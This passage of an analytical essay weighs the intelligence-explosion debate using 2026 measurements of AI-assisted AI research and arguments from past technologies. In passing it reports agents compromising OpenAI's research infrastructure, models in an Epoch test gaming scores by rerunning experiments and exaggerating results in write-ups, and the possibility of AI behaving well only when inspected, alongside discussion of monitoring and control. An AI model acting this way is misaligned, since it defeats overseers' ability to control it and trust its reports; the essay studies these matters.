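This equals 50 only if w is about 2 per cent. If w were 20 per cent, the same researchers would be only about five times as fast. Yudkowsky and Chollet therefore disagree about the size of w, and neither had a measurement of it in 2017.

Chollet's claim that progress is linear is empirical. He says that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. He also says that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky replies that world GDP is an obvious counterexample, and he is right that the general rule is false. But he broadly agrees that recent science has been linear, which he blames on bureaucracy and on every new person having to learn everything from scratch, whereas a machine's knowledge can be copied.

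That is a conjecture, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *Against the singularity hypothesis* offers a rival one. It compares progress to liquid leaving a bottle, which can't flow faster than the neck allows. It also cites Thompson and colleagues' finding that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains. If each advance takes more effort than the last, a machine that escapes bureaucracy will still slow down unless its own abilities grow fast enough to keep up with the added effort.

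### AI doing AI research in 2026

By 2026 AI companies could begin to measure what Chollet and Yudkowsky had guessed at. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at checking training runs, but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models.

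The rapid rise favours Yudkowsky, since machines are taking over work that used to need human brains, but the unevenness favours Chollet. OpenAI's September post of the same name says that its research organisation was by then using 3.1 working days of agents' effort for every day of human work. But OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these counts of activity.

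According to Salvaggio, Anthropic claimed in May that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the company's merged code, meaning code accepted into its shared software. This supports Yudkowsky's view that AI can contribute to the loop, but it is little evidence of how strong the loop is, because the figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to estimate the speed. Salvaggio describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, which found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". On a simple reading, the year would have brought 1.2 years' worth of progress without AI instead of 2, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7. The estimate is hard to check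 because Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. But the estimate agrees with what the company said in August, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports, that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

A speedup of 1.7 is a real feedback effect, and Chollet's essay gives no reason to expect one so large so soon. But it is far too small to determine w. It implies only that at most 60 per cent of research time is beyond AI's help, while Yudkowsky's guess needed 2 per cent. Individual researchers may be gaining more than their company does. In an entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents probably make each Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive, because contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before. If so, something other than the researchers' speed is limiting the company's progress.

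The most striking figure is for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The "loss" measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models on company code that the models had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 of these models and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

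This counts against steady linear progress, at least on this measure, but doesn't show that AI caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved a great deal through later stages of training. That fits gw's account and also shows that the measure leaves out much of that improvement. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad indexes of AI ability show no such break in trend, which METR tentatively attributes to differences in how much models gain from writing longer outputs.

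*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, directly tested whether AI can invent a training method. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to beat a strong existing technique. It compared their results with those of a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent after allowing for how much its technique slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups.

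Newer models that had probably read the paper in training still didn't fully match it, so carrying out an idea seems to be a bottleneck as well as coming up with it. This is the clearest evidence for Chollet's side. But it is only one test, with one method to rediscover, and Owen and Bye also call recent progress exceptionally fast. AI has already become much better at repeating known research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published results from the original code and data, models went from about 20 per cent success in 2024 to near-complete success fifteen months later.

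The technologist Ramez Naam puts a number on the strength of the whole loop. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In terms of the neutron cascade, and on the simplest reading, each unit of progress now causes only 0.1 to 0.2 units more. If k is that number, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k),

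which comes to between 1.11 and 1.25. The loop adds up to a quarter to progress and then dies away. This is the bottleneck argument in a form that Yudkowsky's label can't touch, because it says how large the effect is. It could still be wrong. Naam wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, two months before OpenAI published its losses, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI think the data behind such estimates are shakier than most people realise, and call for experiments.

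Chollet's opposing forces have also appeared in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it imposed further security rules on one model, Astra, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI tracked fell by 59 per cent. But researchers put the machines to other uses, and increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. The restrictions slowed work on Astra but left most of the computing power in use, much as Yudkowsky would expect when people meet a bottleneck.

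## The argument that AI will be safe because past technologies were

Yudkowsky's only reply to one passage of Chollet's essay was his mock argument about hydrogen bombs. The speaker in that argument trusts society to control supernovas because society has regulated hydrogen bombs and kept them from terrorists.

One of Yudkowsky's objections is that putting bombs and supernovas in the same class doesn't make the same safeguards work on both. Safeguards on bombs work because of particular facts about bombs. A hydrogen bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which only large, conspicuous plants can make, and inspectors can check those plants. Its owners can put locks on it, and rival states can deter them from using it. None of these safeguards would work on a supernova, which has no production plant, trigger or owner.

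His other objection is that a shared scale doesn't help either. The largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet one in 1961, released about 2.1 × 10¹⁷ joules, and a supernova releases about 10⁴⁴. The ratio is

10⁴⁴ / (2.1 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 5 × 10²⁶,

or nearly 89 doublings. A bunker that survives the first few tells us nothing about the last.

The record with bombs is also less reassuring than the speaker suggests. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Neither went off, but the accident tested their safeguards in a way nobody had planned.

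The same argument about AI goes like this:

1. People feared past technologies, and those technologies proved manageable.
2. AI is a technology.
3. Therefore AI will prove manageable.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, comes close to making this argument. It calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong." Its examples include the New Republic's announcement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, and the claim in the early 1970s that the Earth couldn't sustain four billion people, though it now has eight billion.

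Neither example is a technology, so the class has expanded from "technologies" to "things people worried about". The famines didn't come partly because plant breeders developed wheat and rice that yielded far more. The ozone layer is a similar case, since governments agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying it. Such cases show that people can manage a danger they take seriously, but they give little reason to stop taking dangers seriously.

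### The record of past warnings

The best-known comparison is with coffee. Algon, who writes the blog algon33, reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee. Charles II of England did have such fears. A podcast transcript on Human Progress quotes his proclamation of December 1675, in which he declared that coffee houses had produced "very evil and dangerous effects", such as tradesmen wasting their time. He ordered them all to close the following January, but backed down before the ban took effect.

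Algon argued in October 2025 that many of these warnings were right. Coffee houses were breeding grounds for revolution, machines put textile workers out of work, and books weakened the habit of memorising long poems. An article in the coffee magazine Sprudge repeats the tradition that French revolutionaries plotted in coffee houses. The article is about *Innovation and Its Enemies*, in which the Harvard professor Calestous Juma uses the history of coffee to discuss current disputes over AI and gene editing.

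Algon doesn't claim that the warnings were wholly correct. People got many details wrong, the worst predictions failed, and he thinks the benefits outweighed the losses. He also gives no evidence for some of his examples, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. His case refutes the claim that the warnings were all wrong, but not the claim that society coped. Some people, such as hand-loom weavers, lost their living to machines, but the country as a whole did cope.

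Other technologies did cause widespread harm. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and other public health experts warned that lead in petrol would poison people. Companies sold leaded petrol for decades afterwards, and it poisoned children all over the world.

More recently, LeCun said at a Paris trade fair that large language models are the same kind of technology as the printing press, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had resisted printing, but that it brought mass literacy and the Enlightenment. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he was attacking an American decision to block foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

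This argument is better than the one from coffee because LeCun points out that printing and language models both spread knowledge. That similarity supports the conclusion that restricting access has a downside. The argument doesn't address whether AI might act against people's wishes, since a printing press prints only what its printer sets in type. LeCun himself made an exception for safety.

A fair count of past warnings would help, but nobody seems to have made one. Someone asked several people in AI safety for a dataset of past predictions of technological doom, and none of them knew of any. This led to a proposal to pay researchers up to $20,000 to build one. It would record, among other things, whether the people giving each warning were also building the technology, and whether the warning would have survived careful scrutiny at the time. These details matter because experts who help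 build a technology presumably know more about it than outsiders do.

A critic of the proposal compared warnings about AI to an earlier scare over molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom. In about 2005, some campaigners expected the technology within ten years and feared an arms race in it. Some of the same people now warn about AI. The nanotechnology scare came to nothing because the engineering proved far too hard, whereas AI already exists and keeps improving. The episode is a reason to distrust the campaigners' forecasts of what engineers can build, but a much weaker reason to think that a powerful technology would be harmless once built.

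Single examples are nearly worthless without a fair count. Scott Alexander, whom Algon mentions as a critic of the coffee argument, considered what such an example could legitimately show. It can refute someone who is certain that every feared technology ends in disaster, but hardly anyone believes that. It can remind people of the many other false alarms they have heard about, but then the speaker has to show that false alarms are more common than cases such as tobacco, where people worried too little. It can also serve as a data point if the speaker didn't go looking for it.

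The last condition makes a large difference. Suppose we don't know whether 90 per cent of such warnings are false alarms or only 50 per cent. Someone who draws one warning at random and finds a false alarm has given us evidence for the higher figure, by a factor of

0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.

Someone who searched history for a false alarm would have found one whether or not AI is safe, so the Bayes factor is 1 / 1 = 1 and we learn nothing about AI's safety from the example. The coffee example was almost certainly chosen this way.

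Extinction raises another difficulty, because only survivors can examine the record. They will find no human extinction in it, whether humanity's chance of lasting this long was 99 per cent or 1 per cent. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers disagree about how far it reaches, since one could also treat our survival as evidence that past risks were low. The effect hides only disasters that leave no observers, so survivors can still count epidemics and reactor accidents.

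### How the choice of class sets the answer

Suppose that someone did compile the record and wanted to turn it into a probability. Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky applied to a biased coin, offers a way. Treat each technology as a flip of the same coin, with an unknown chance p of disaster, and begin by regarding every value of p as equally likely. After n harmless cases and no disasters, the chance that the next case is a disaster is

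∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2).

If AI belongs with ninety-eight technologies that people feared and that did no great harm, the rule gives 1 per cent. If it belongs with machines that can out-plan people, a class with no past members, the rule gives 50 per cent. A class with eight harmless members would give 10 per cent. AI is the same in all three calculations, so the choice of class accounts for the whole fifty-fold gap between the highest and lowest answers. None of these figures is a forecast of AI risk. The 50 per cent reflects no evidence, because when n is zero the rule returns the average of the values of p we started with.

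The estimate also depends on what counts as a disaster. If leaded petrol is one of the ninety-eight and we count it as a disaster, the estimated risk doubles to (1 + 1)/(98 + 2).

The rule treats the cases as flips of one coin, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that the same causes are at work in all of them. The Japanese students' essays fit that assumption well. For technologies, we have to ask what made the earlier ones manageable. Steam boilers, for example, killed many people in the nineteenth century, but each explosion was local, and engineers and governments could learn from it before the next. A boiler also behaves the same way whether or not it is being inspected. The history of boilers is a good guide if AI shares these features, but a poor one if an AI can behave well under inspection and badly afterwards, or if its first serious failure is too large to recover from,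 however many other technologies we add to the list.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use causes of this kind to argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal."

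"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's effects will arrive over decades, and distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use them. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines, and the benefits barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A widely known tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect the disease early. DeepMind's AlphaZero could master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because learning by trial and error on the road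 would have been too dangerous.

Slow adoption gives people time to use controls such as audits, continuous monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and the computer security rule of giving a program access only to what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can train a model never to help a criminal, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and browsers. They think the same defences would help against an AI that pursued the wrong goal on its own. Such an AI would also have to prove itself on small tasks before anyone trusted it with large ones. For example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off long before they let it run a factory.

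Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear technology in almost the opposite way to the mock argument. They compare accidents with civilian AI to those with nuclear power, and reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build weapons, but there was no similar race to build unsafe power stations, because a country that builds one suffers most of the harm itself. They expect the same incentive to restrain careless use of AI. They exclude military AI, where they accept that the incentives differ. They also admit that regulators responded slowly to social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Because they chose these cases for the causes behind them, a critic can check whether the same causes apply to AI.

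The argument isn't a harmless supernova fallacy, because it wouldn't make a supernova look safe. Every step fails when applied to a supernova, which does its damage whether or not anyone redesigns a factory, and which nobody can try out on small tasks first. Anyone who disagrees with the argument has to show that adoption will be fast or that the controls will fail.

By November 2026 the position had become more demanding. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They argue that institutions need serious reform and that resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks, is the most neglected defence. They also want to remove some of the bottlenecks, and ask, for instance, how to speed up the clinical trials that limit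 how fast AI can bring new medicines to patients. That seems sensible for medicine, but it means that people can speed up adoption, and they will often have good reasons to, so safety depends more on the other defences.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, replies to the 2025 essay's claims about these causes. The project, which forecasts very fast progress, argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, however long the cautious ones take. Hospitals may have been slow to buy good sepsis software, but in one survey 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The survey is good evidence that use can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that control over decisions can pass to AI as fast, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to do.

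Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more troubling when applied to AI companies, which face little regulation and use their own newest models almost at once. AI could therefore speed up AI research a great deal before any hospital or factory changed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk lies mainly in deployment, but a company that uses agents on its own systems has deployed them. Slow adoption elsewhere did not protect OpenAI when its agents compromised its research infrastructure, though the company noticed and responded, as monitoring is supposed to allow.

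Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most deeply with AI Futures Project about how capable AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor think control is tractable because they don't expect AI to be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be there, and compares the idea to timing the fastest human sprinter and taking the result for the speed of light. It expects ordinary computer security to fail against a much more capable AI, as it does against a national intelligence service. Spy agencies also have good security but still have to worry about whether their own staff are loyal, and the equivalent concern for AI is alignment.

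In November 2025 members of the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI is a normal technology until it becomes "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. The signatories also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. They still disagree about whether other controls can make up for failed alignment once AI is far more capable than people. Both camps therefore regard past technologies as a fair guide to the AI of 2025, but they disagree about how soon and how suddenly that will change.

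### Warnings that rest on precedent

Frightening precedents are no more conclusive than reassuring ones. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. Alexander admits that he found this persuasive, then noticed that it has much the same form as the argument about coffee. The example shows that a distinguished expert can be wrong to call something impossible, but experts have also been right to do so, as with perpetual motion machines.

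Someone could just as easily abuse Laplace's rule to predict disaster, by putting AI in the class of minds more capable than any other on Earth. The only past member is humanity, which has been a disaster for many other species. With one disaster in one case, the rule gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67 per cent. That figure is no more reliable than the 1 per cent from ninety-eight safe technologies. The comparison with humanity might still be informative, but only if someone can show that AI would compete with people for the things they need, and that people couldn't stop it.

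In its reply, AI Futures Project relies on a frightening precedent of its own, the start of the Covid pandemic. In March 2020 Tyler Cowen described a dispute between "growthers", who extrapolated from the rapid spread of the virus in Wuhan, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because most of the world doesn't change quickly. The growthers were right. AI Futures Project sees the base-raters' mistake in Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk that may turn out to be zero. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't use a base rate for AI catastrophe and say that "no useful reference class" exists for it.

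The writers concede that a critic could counter the example of Covid with the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, when some people feared that gas from its tail would poison the Earth. The two cases differed in the evidence about causes that people could have examined at the time. The gas in a comet's tail is far too thin to poison anyone, whereas by March 2020 the virus was passing easily from person to person and had reached dozens of countries.
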